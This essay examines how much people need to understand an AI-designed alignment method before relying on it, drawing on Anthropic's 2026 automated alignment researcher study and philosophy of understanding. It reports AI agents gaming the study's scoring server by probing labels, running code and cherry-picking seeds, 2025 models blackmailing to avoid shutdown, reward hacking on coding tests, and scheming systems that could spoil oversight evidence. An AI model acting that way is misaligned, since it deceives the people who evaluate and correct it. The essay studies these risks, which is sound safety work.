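# How well must people understand an alignment method designed by AI before relying on it?

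## What AI-designed alignment methods are, and what relying on one involves

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Today these systems are mostly large language models, which write text and computer code and, increasingly, take actions on a computer. Developers shape the models' behaviour through training, rather than writing it down as a set of rules, and then test the result.

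Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust a model's numerical parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, either on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards some of the model's answers and the rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Most alignment training belongs to this second stage, and some of it is quite simple. In tests, several models from 2025 resorted to blackmail when people were about to shut them down. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that some example data, some reinforcement-learning prompts and some synthetic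 data for the reward reduced this kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

That "essentially zero" comes from testing, which is the other half of the work. Leike's team relies most on automated auditing, in which an auditing model receives a scenario and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but also the best measure of alignment his team has.

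An alignment method is a training, testing or oversight technique meant to make AI systems safe. It is AI-designed if an AI system did most of the design work, which means having the idea, trying it out and revising it. Writing the code for a person's idea is not enough. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code on Leike's team, but that alone would not make the team's methods AI-designed.

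### Anthropic's study of April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents designed alignment methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical account, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a shorter post for a wider audience. Anthropic uses "automated alignment researcher", or AAR, to mean an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments.

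The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) introduced as an analogy. If AI systems become much more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully judge. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so researchers let a small model stand in for the people and a larger one for the system they supervise. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers, which makes it the weak teacher. They then train a large model, the strong student, on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. Finally they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how good it could have been. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

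$$PGR = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%, and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the large model, a PGR of 0.75. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student scores 0 if it copies its teacher perfectly, including the teacher's mistakes. A student that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

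In the April study, the teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student was one with four billion, both from the openly available Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had an isolated workspace, a vague starting direction, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions. After five more days, or 800 hours of work across all the agents, they had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The difference is very large, although the comparison is not quite equal, because the agents started with the human-tuned methods and could invent new ones, while the two researchers were tuning existing ones.

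Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93 on the chat task.

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Searches the student's internal representations for a signal of which reply is better, favours examples where that signal and the teacher agree, then nudges the parameters towards answers that are confident and stay the same when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
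| EM posterior | Estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, and trains on corrected labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student internally groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Measures how much the student learns from each example in a trial run, and softens the labels it learns least from | 0.62 |

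The second of these repays a closer look, because Anthropic later tried it on a commercial model. The method begins by putting each pair of replies to the untrained base model in several wordings and in both orders, and recording how strongly and how steadily the model's output favours one of them. It then fits a statistical model of the teacher's mistakes, in which the chance of a mistake varies from example to example with features such as the teacher's confidence. Bayes' rule combines the two:

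$$P(\text{true label} \mid \text{teacher's label}) \propto P(\text{teacher's label} \mid \text{true label}) \times P(\text{true label})$$

The last factor comes from the base model's answers, which the estimate falls back on where the teacher is unreliable. The student trains on the estimates, its predictions feed into a new model of the teacher's mistakes, and the cycle runs twice. The "EM" in the name stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. The scheme requires the base model's answers to carry some information.

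The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On programming problems, agents were supposed to judge whether code was correct, but they ran it and read off the answer. Some trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever happened to score best, and built the next one on it. Others extracted the correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

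Unlimited scoring also affects the honest results. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could tune their methods against the chat test set, which in effect made it a validation set. The 0.97 therefore does not come from a held-out test, one that a method's designer never saw and could not optimise for. To get closer to such a test, the researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming tasks, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human-tuned result for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy dependence on the student's answers before training, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics.

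The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It tested EM posterior, which the technical paper calls "one of" the top performers and which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The gain was half a point, within the noise. The trial does not show how the method that reached 0.97 would have done, although press coverage such as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* took the result to mean that the winning method had failed, and Anthropic's post calls the tested method the agents' "most effective". The result does fit the pattern from the programming tasks. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and the researchers suspect that this was because they elicited those preferences crudely. They had tried only a forced choice between A and B, in a single token.

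Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, although they had expected many of the successful directions to fail and call overlap density "alien". They report that understanding and checking the ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. "For now, we're still able to interpret what the AARs have done and why," Anthropic writes. This is the researchers' own judgement, and they describe no test of it. They also do not expect this understanding to last. If developers reward agents only for results, they write, the agents will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, which they call "alien science". They suggest training the agents to keep their work legible.

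### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Anthropic picked weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts agree on whether a result meets them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but many are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down exactly how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is also systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely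 accepted without good evidence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith similarly sets apart "number-go-up" research, where the main question is whether a quantitative metric improved.

A single study can contain both kinds of task. Computing a PGR is crisp, but judging how much a small model teaching a larger one tells us about people supervising a superhuman system is fuzzy, and no PGR can settle it. Even scoring the results in the April study took judgement, because somebody had to decide that running the code was cheating and that probing the student's internal representations was not.

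Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, but he thinks automated alignment research can get a long way without such progress, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas, using PGR in one and automated auditing in another. Bowkis and colleagues answer that work that looks crisp involves many small judgement calls. In their example, an AI agent writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to check for it.

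### Three degrees of reliance

People rely on a method when they act as if it works and their actions would do harm if it did not. How much harm depends on what they use the method for.

The lowest-stakes way to rely on a method is to use it in an experiment. For example, researchers might use overlap density to select training data in a further study of small models. If the method is worse than they believe, they lose time and perhaps publish a wrong conclusion, which later work can correct. Anthropic's trial on Sonnet 4 had similar stakes.

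A developer takes on more risk by using the method to train a model for the public, because failures then reach people outside the laboratory. Often the developer can still repair them. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to gaming the tests on programming tasks, and by his team's measures later models were much better aligned. Relying on the method in this way is tolerable provided that failures come to light, the harm in the meantime is bearable, and the developer can retrain or withdraw the model in time. Release alone guarantees none of these. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Putting a system to full use and watching what happens is the most informative test, but if a failure would be catastrophic,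 the developer learns of it too late, as when a drug trial kills the patient. Safer tests may not measure what matters.

People rely on an alignment method most heavily when they use it to align a successor AI that will do later safety research. Bowkis and colleagues model this as a sequence. Agent N works with human researchers to align Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that aligns Agent N+2, and people hand over more of the work at each step. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that it might one day want Claude to "directly align its stronger successors". If the method fails, the flawed successor helps produce the evidence people would use to find the flaw.

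At each step, people decide whether to go ahead based on what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the evidence of how likely an AI system is to be safe. In their version, it is the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment can be wrong because some of the research behind it is wrong, or because people combine sound research badly. Suppose that each of ten studies would miss a scheming model half of the time. All ten would miss it about once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent, but half of the time if they shared a mistaken assumption and failed together. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but here an overconfident assessment can lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

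A method can move from the second degree to the third without anyone deciding that it should. Claude models already write research code for Anthropic's alignment team and carry out much of its auditing, so a method that helps to train the next public Claude also helps to train a model that does safety research. The reliance stays moderate because people can still read and check that model's work.

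Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the paper that introduced PGR, wrote that to trust strong methods "it is also important to understand *when* and *why* they work". They were writing about methods designed by people. With a method designed by an AI system, such as EM posterior, one person might be able to rerun it and get 0.78 again, or explain why the teacher's mistakes are correctable at all. Another might have predicted that it would stall wherever the base model's preferences are faint, or might follow the argument that the method leads to a safe model but accept each step without checking it. Which of these abilities do people need before they build an experiment on the method, before they release a model trained with it, and before they let that model take over the research?

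## Four things that "understanding" can mean

People who say they understand an alignment method may be claiming any of four grades of understanding. Reproduction means they can rerun the method and get the reported result. Explanation means they can say correctly why it works. Failure prediction means they can say in advance where it will stop working. Top-level grasp means only that they follow the argument for trusting it.

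All four are abilities, so an examiner can test them by setting a task and seeing whether someone manages it. A feeling of understanding is little use to an examiner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes an argument by the philosopher of science Henk de Regt that people can understand something without feeling that they do, and can feel that they understand it when they don't.

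The philosopher Alison Hills makes the link between understanding and ability more precise. On her account, people understand why something is so when they have the relationship between the fact and its reason under their control. Someone could believe, only because a friend said so, that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, and have little sense of how the two ideas connect. People who understand the connection can explain it, explain similar cases, and draw the conclusion themselves once they learn the reason. Emily Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, replies that these abilities are the same kind that ordinary knowledge involves and do not amount to a special practical skill. The dispute hardly matters for testing, since both sides accept that a person who understands can do these things.

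| Grade | What a person can do | How an examiner would test it | Main cost | Errors it leaves uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Rerun the method and get the reported result | Hand over the written description and ask for the result from a fresh start | Computing time and engineering work | A bad measure of success, which gives the same misleading number every time |
| Explanation | Say correctly why the method works | Ask what would happen if one ingredient changed, then change it | Control experiments, and skilled people to design them | Failures under conditions that the explanation does not cover |
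| Failure prediction | Say in advance where the method will stop working | Collect written forecasts for new situations, then try the situations | Building the situations and running the method in them | Failures that nobody thought to ask about, or that nobody could safely stage |
| Top-level grasp | Follow how the main claims support the conclusion, taking the claims on trust | Remove or alter a claim and ask what happens to the conclusion | Writing the argument so that people can read it, then reading it | A false claim anywhere below the top level |

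How much work each grade of understanding takes depends on the method, but checking a number is usually easier than finding out how far it applies. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) makes this point about mathematics and physics. Anyone can rerun a numerical result if its author has preserved the code and the computing environment, but it takes an expert to judge where a physical approximation holds. The same is probably true of alignment methods, except that rerunning the training of a large commercial model is itself expensive.

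### An invented cure for flattery

This example and its numbers are invented. A company's chat model flatters its users. It praises weak essays and gives up correct answers when a user disagrees. An AI agent proposes to train the model on its own non-flattering answers. The agent collects 5,000 messages that tend to invite flattery and has the model answer each one ten times. A second model, the grader, throws out the flattering answers, and the agent fine-tunes the chat model on the rest. The agent reports that the share of flattering answers on 500 new messages fell from 40% to 8%.

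An engineer can reproduce this result if they sample new answers, train from a new random starting point, and get close to 8%. In a stricter test, the engineer rebuilds the method from its description without seeing the agent's code, which also shows whether the description is complete. Both tests catch invented figures, and training from a new starting point also catches results that depend on luck, such as when some agents in Anthropic's April 2026 study picked out lucky starting points. But if the grader recognises flattery only by its compliments, the training teaches the model to drop the compliments and keep agreeing with mistaken users, and every rerun gives 8% again.

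Explanation concerns why the number fell. Perhaps the model already gave honest answers some of the time, and training on them made them more frequent. Or perhaps the grader mistakes bluntness for honesty, so the answers it passed were mostly blunt and the model learned to be blunt. Both explanations fit the fall from 40% to 8%.

James Woodward's theory of explanation suggests a way to decide between these meanings. Woodward (1997) argued that an explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would change if the conditions changed, which answers what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. Hitchcock and Woodward add that the change must be an idealised intervention, which affects the outcome only through the condition it alters. Researchers try to approximate this in controlled experiments.

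The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates the theory with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength is

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. A physicist can derive this from Coulomb's law, the basic law of electric force, together with the shape of the wire. The same derivation shows that the field halves when the distance doubles, and a similar one gives the field for a wire that someone has bent into a loop. The colour of the wire has no place in the explanation, because repainting it would leave the field as it was.

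An examiner can ask the same kind of question about the flattery cure. What would happen if the company trained a copy of the model on honest answers rewritten to be long and gentle? Flattery should still fall if the cure worked because of honesty, but not if it worked because of bluntness. What if another copy trained on answers that bluntly agreed with the user? If bluntness was the cause, the grader's score should improve anyway. A researcher who can explain the method gives the right answers before anyone runs the experiments. Someone who has only memorised the explanation will probably get stuck, because the memorised sentence does not mention gentle answers.

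Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding discusses Bradford Skow's example of a person who knows that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid. Skow says this person does not yet understand why it turned red, because they do not know how acid changes the paper's color. Stephen Grimm objects that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. People understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few of them know the chemistry.

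Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of how nerve cells fire gives a role to channels in the cell membrane but does not specify the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. For that reason, Carl Craver regards it as only a "mechanism sketch". His critics think that leaving out detail can make an explanation better.

Being able to answer the what-if questions is a reasonable level of understanding to require before relying on a method. "It works because the model trained on non-flattering answers" is not enough, because it leaves open whether the model learned honesty or bluntness. "It works because honest answers became more frequent" may be enough, even if nobody can trace the change through the model's parameters, as long as it leads to correct predictions about what will happen where real use differs from the tests.

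Even a correct explanation can have a limited range. The entry on causal explanation uses the example of a spring, which obeys Hooke's law:

$$F = -kX$$

Under Hooke's law, a stretched spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension X, and the constant k measures the spring's stiffness. Stretching the spring too far breaks it, and the law no longer describes it. Woodward and Hitchcock call a generalisation invariant under the changes for which it continues to hold. Failure prediction is the ability to say in advance roughly how far the spring can stretch before it breaks.

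In the invented case, a tester might reason that the method can only use honest answers that the model already gives. When a user shares a poem about a parent who has died, all ten answers may flatter. The grader then throws out all ten, and the model learns nothing about such poems. The tester therefore predicts that the model will keep flattering users who share them. She makes the same prediction for long conversations, because the training messages all stood alone. An examiner would write down her forecasts for, say, twenty new situations and then try them. The method has to work in some of the twenty, or a person who predicted failure everywhere would pass. Proper scoring rules for forecasts also address this problem. The test misses any change in behavior that the listed situations don't bring out. For example, the model might have started to find fault with good work, while the twenty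 situations might contain only bad work.

Top-level grasp concerns the argument for releasing the model. The agent's argument has four supporting claims:

- The 500 test messages resemble what users send.
- The grader recognises flattery.
- The share of flattering answers fell from 40% to 8%.
- The training did no damage elsewhere.

From these the agent concludes that the model flatters rarely enough to release. Supporting claims like these are lemmas, the mathematical term for results that a larger proof depends on. A manager with a top-level grasp can say what each lemma contributes and how much of the conclusion would remain without it. To test her, an examiner could replace "the grader recognises flattery" with "the grader recognises compliments" and see whether she notices that the conclusion no longer follows. But she has taken the lemmas on trust, so if the text says "flattery" and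 the grader actually recognises compliments, she will approve the model.

### Reading a proof from the top

Mathematics teachers have a similar problem when a student says that a proof makes sense. In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) argue that students can understand a proof in two ways, through its individual statements and the logic that links them, and as a whole. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, lists the seven kinds of question in their model. Three ask what the terms and statements mean, what logical role a statement plays, and what justifies a claim. The other four ask students to summarise the proof, divide it into modules, apply its ideas to another problem, and illustrate it with examples. The post describes using the model to set multiple-choice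 questions for a third-year analysis course. Students found them quite hard, and the mean score was around 75%.

A standard proof from number theory shows how far apart these questions can be. It establishes that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. Suppose that there were only finitely many, ending with some prime p. Multiply all of them together except 3, then multiply by 4 and add 3:

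$$M = 4 \times (7 \times 11 \times 19 \times \dots \times p) + 3$$

M is odd and leaves a remainder of 3. A product of numbers that each leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1, so at least one prime factor of M must leave a remainder of 3. But no prime in the supposedly complete list divides M, so the list is missing a prime, which contradicts the assumption.

A local question would be why M must have a factor that leaves a remainder of 3. A question about the whole proof might be whether the same trick works for primes that leave a remainder of 1. It does not, because 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave a remainder of 3. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues worry that students can answer some questions by matching symbols, and suggest giving them a poor choice of M and asking why the proof would fail. Here an examiner could put the 3 back into the product. With only 3 and 7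 on the list, M becomes 4 × 3 × 7 + 3 = 87 = 3 × 29. The only factor that leaves a remainder of 3 is the 3 already on the list, so the contradiction disappears.

Top-level grasp resembles being able to summarise a proof and divide it into modules without being able to justify each claim. This comparison is an inference, since the 2012 model is about undergraduates and proofs, and an argument that an AI model is safe seldom has the certainty of a proof. Still, some mathematicians value an overview for its own sake. In *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, Hamami and Morris (2019) quote the logician John Alan Robinson, who wrote that such a view of a proof explains it "in a sense", though the explanation is "neither rigorous nor complete". According to a footnote in the 2012 paper, mathematicians also brought up the ability to recognise where a proof stops being routine, which earlier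 research on teaching had not discussed. This ability would help the manager in the example, because if she could tell that the lemma about the grader was the difficult one, she would know where to send somebody to check.

### Having one grade without another

Reaching one grade of understanding does not imply having reached those below it, although it might seem to. People therefore cannot test only for the highest grade and assume the rest.

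In medicine, people can often reproduce a result without being able to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal explanation notes that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug leads to recovery without revealing how the drug acts. Other doctors can repeat the trial and still not learn the mechanism. The same happens in machine learning, where people use training techniques such as batch normalisation and the Lion optimiser without a settled account of why they work. It is just as common for people to be able to explain a result but not reproduce it. An academic outside the company might explain the flattery cure, and confirm the explanation on a small open model, but be unable to reproduce the company's 8% because the company keeps its model's parameters private.

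People who can reproduce a method cannot necessarily predict its failures either. In the April study, Wen and colleagues only discovered that their agents' second-best method failed on programming tasks when they ran it on those tasks. Conversely, a good forecaster might foresee such a failure from the method's description without ever running it.

Explanation and failure prediction are more closely related, but someone who can explain a method may still be unable to predict its failures. On Woodward's theory, an explanation answers questions about what would happen under other conditions, which seem to include questions about failure. But the theory requires only that the generalisation behind an explanation hold under some changes, and the range may be narrow. People can know why a spring pulls back without knowing how far it will stretch. Likewise, a researcher may have shown that the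 flattery cure makes honest answers more frequent without knowing which subjects the model has any honest answers on.

People can also make good predictions that they cannot explain. Philosophers often cite the chicken-sexer, who can tell a chick's sex but cannot say how. A tester who had watched a dozen similar cures wear off in long conversations could predict that this one would too. She would often be right, but she would have little basis for predicting how a new kind of method would behave.

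Someone can have a top-level grasp of an argument without understanding its details, and the reverse is also possible. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) studied students' understanding of structured proofs, which set out the main line of argument first and fill in the details later. Students who read structured proofs picked out a good summary more often than those who read ordinary proofs. They did somewhat worse at justifying particular steps, although the difference was usually not statistically significant. A reader can also check every line of a proof and be unable to state its main idea. In the company, an engineer with this gap would be able to reproduce all the agent's numbers but would never have asked what anyone wants to conclude from them. The manager has the opposite gap. She knows that the conclusion depends on the test messages resembling real ones, but she doesn't know where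 the resemblance ends, so she cannot predict where the model will flatter.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people who can summarize a proof well also tend to understand its details. In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) had students write summaries of a proof, which judges then compared in pairs. The scores seem to have also reflected how well students understood the details, and Davies argues that proof comprehension in early undergraduate mathematics is a single dimension. If so, a good summary is decent evidence that a beginner understands the steps. But two things can be correlated across people without one being a reliable measure of the other in a particular person, as with height and weight. People may also learn an alignment method from a lucid summary written by an AI system, and the study is a poor guide to that case because its students wrote their own summaries.

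### The method, the model and the argument

"Understanding" can mean understanding the method, the model it produces, or the argument that the model is safe. These are easy to confuse.

The flattery cure is a short procedure that a competent engineer could learn in an afternoon. The model is much harder to understand. Most of its behaviour comes from pretraining and other fine-tuning, so even a perfect explanation of the cure accounts for only one change in that behaviour. Two runs of the cure might both end at 8% but leave models that flatter in different situations. Anthropic's statement in April that it could still interpret what its agents had done "and why" was about the agents' work. Even if that statement is true, people could still know very little about how the models from the experiments reach their answers.

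A company could also understand its model better than the method used to train it. Suppose it tested one trained model widely enough to know when the model flattered users, but didn't know why the training had worked. That might be enough to release that model. It would help much less if the company wanted to reuse the method on a more capable successor, which might respond differently to the training.

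An argument that a model is safe differs from either. John Greco, whose work is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding, distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle for understanding the streets, but people can also make the map itself their object and study its colours and lettering. The agent's argument is meant to be a vehicle for understanding the model, which is what an overall safety assessment is about. When the manager works out how the four lemmas fit together, she is learning about the argument. However well she understands it, it may be wrong about the model, just as a map may show a street that doesn't exist.

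This is one reason people with only a top-level grasp can overestimate how much they understand. An argument with four clear claims is far easier to hold in mind than a model with billions of parameters, and people who have mastered the argument may believe they understand the model.

The grades mean slightly different things for different objects. Predicting the failure of the method means saying which models or subjects it will not work for. Predicting the failure of the model means saying in which conversations it will flatter, and predicting the failure of the argument means saying which discovery would overturn it. The manager might be quite good at the last of these. "If it turned out that the grader was only looking for compliments, we would have to start again" is a correct prediction about the argument, but it doesn't establish whether the grader is doing that.

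### Understanding that a team shares

Together, the engineer, researcher, tester and manager at the invented company have all four grades of understanding, though no one person does. Whether the company understands its method depends on whether they can combine what they know when it matters.

Mathematics has a similar division. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians and drew on an earlier study and the philosophical literature. They identified three general strategies for reading a published proof: going through it line by line, going through it module by module, and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read it. So mathematicians often trust a colleague's reading of a proof, even though anyone with the training could check it.

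Some kinds of understanding are easier than others to gain from what a colleague says. If somebody says the next train leaves at 4:15, the listener now knows it too. Myles Burnyeat argued that understanding is not passed on this way. Hills's reason is that understanding is an ability, and abilities are difficult or impossible to pass on by talking. Other philosophers think this is too pessimistic. Grimm points out that if someone arrives late and says "traffic", the person waiting understands at once why they are late. One word is enough because the listener already knows how traffic delays people.

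At the company, the engineer can simply tell the manager that the result reproduces. The tester can give the manager her list of predicted failures, but the manager will not learn from it how to make predictions about situations that are not on it. How much the researcher's explanation helps the manager depends on how much the manager already knows about training.

Sharing the understanding among several people also opens gaps between them. Say that the engineer has read the grader's instructions and knows that they mention only compliments. It does not occur to him to bring this up, because he does not know how much the argument depends on the grader. The manager knows how much it does, but she has never seen the instructions. Together they know all the facts that show the argument to be unsound, but neither knows enough alone to see this, so the company releases the model.

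Testing the four of them separately would not reveal this. An examiner would do better to ask the whole team a question that no member could answer alone, such as what would happen to the case for release if users started asking for agreement instead of praise. To answer it, they have to find out who knows what. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, argues that the purpose of the concept of understanding why is to help people identify good explainers. A team can manage with one good explainer for each part of a method if the others know who that is and can reach them. If that explainer leaves, the team may lose the ability to answer new questions about that part, even though it still has the documents.

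The AI agent that designed an alignment method may be the best one to explain it. People can ask it as many questions as they like, and its answers may be correct. But if they can only repeat those answers, they are like the person who believes in giving to charity because a friend said so. To test whether they understand more than that, an examiner would have to ask them the what-if questions without letting them consult the agent.

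## The view that reproduction and test results are enough

Some would say that people may rely on an AI-designed method once others have rerun it and got the same result, and it has passed held-out tests. On this view, a developer needs to know whether the method works, and can find that out without knowing why, so an explanation is welcome but not required. Questioning people about how the method works takes time and, on this view, tests the wrong thing.

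The standard is stricter than it may sound. For example, the PGR of 0.97 from Anthropic's April 2026 study would not have met it, because the score did not come from a held-out test.

### Drugs that nobody can fully explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because patients who take it do better, though how it stabilises mood is still unexplained. The US label reproduced on the Drugs.com page *Lithium Carbonate* dates the drug's first approval to 1970, and the label text on DrugCentral, a drug database, still gives the mechanism as "unknown".

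Medicine also has many plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting the supplements to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

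If this carries over to alignment, a convincing explanation of a method is weaker evidence than a good trial of it. The lesson may apply even more strongly there, because an AI agent can write a fluent explanation for any method, including one that doesn't work.

But doctors know more about lithium than that it works. The label approved by the FDA, the US drug regulator, carries a boxed warning that lithium can become toxic at doses close to the ones that help, and that clinics should be able to measure its level in the blood promptly and accurately before they start treatment. So doctors who cannot explain how lithium works can still predict one of its main failures and test how close a patient is to it. This makes lithium a good argument against demanding an explanation, but a weaker one for relying on reproduction and test results alone. A defender of the view can fairly reply that doctors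 can learn a toxic dose by watching patients, with no theory of the drug.

A case from medical software shows why it matters what a test covers. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital could have used the network to find patients who needed more than the usual care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

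For this reason, people who defend opaque tools in medicine usually want regulators to approve each tool for particular uses, as they do with drugs, and to keep checking it afterwards. An alignment method could have a label like a drug's, listing the models and failures people have tested it on. Using a method tested only on small models to train a much more capable successor would be like prescribing a drug for a disease that its trials didn't include.

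### What makes a process reliable

Reliabilism, a view in philosophy, is a general version of this argument. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. People were justified in trusting their eyesight long before anyone understood optics. Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. No scientist can follow every step of a large simulation, but scientists can be justified in believing its results if it is reliable. They can judge its reliability by checking the program, comparing its output with real data, testing whether the results survive small changes, looking at how earlier simulations turned out, and drawing on expert knowledge.

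Durán and Formanek wrote about simulations, so applying their view to AI-designed methods is an inference. In this case, an agent would propose methods, and people would test them and accept the ones that pass as working. The reliability of this process depends on the tests and on how many bad methods the agent proposes.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 methods, of which 100 work. A test passes 90% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't. That lets through 90 good methods and 45 bad ones, so a third of the accepted methods are bad. A second test with the same error rates would leave 81 good methods and about 2 bad ones if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If it missed the same flaws as the first test, all 45 bad methods would pass again, and its only effect would be to reject nine good ones.

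Adding tests therefore helps only if they can give wrong results for different reasons. Somebody has to understand what each test measures to judge whether this is so. That requires less than understanding why the method works, but it means people cannot simply count how many tests the method passes.

Reliabilism also faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Every process belongs to many types, and the types can have different success rates. Someone deciding whether to trust EM posterior on a new model could look at the record of methods that correct noisy labels, of methods designed by Claude, or of methods that worked on small models and were then tried on large ones. Test results alone don't show which record to use.

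### Trusting the researcher

People often rely on research because they trust whoever did it. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how it was produced. In his example, a reader can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook written by professors by checking the physics or by asking what sort of people wrote it and how. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and the process matters more as people become less able to evaluate the output.

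Held-out tests are output-focused, since they examine the method the AI produced. An AI agent could also build a reputation. If fifty of its methods had passed their tests and gone on to work well, people might accept the fifty-first after less testing, as they would from a colleague with a good record.

Carlsmith points out that trust in human colleagues depends on more than their track record. Researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is mostly trying to do good work. This kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so people may have to check its research more closely than they would the same research from a person. Even an AI system that isn't scheming may exploit flaws in the evaluation or tell its reviewers what they want to hear.

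Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a question about generalisation. People know how an AI system performs on work they can check, and they want to know whether it will do as well on work they can't. Behavioural experiments and tools for examining what happens inside the model can both provide evidence about this. But a scheming system could spoil the behavioural evidence by doing honest work wherever it expected people to check. A long record of good methods would then be weak evidence that the most important one was also good.

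Full deference to AI researchers would be what Carlsmith calls hand-off, when people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. He does not think automating alignment research requires this. AI systems could work at the level of the best human researchers while people still evaluate the results, perhaps stepping in only when they find a problem.

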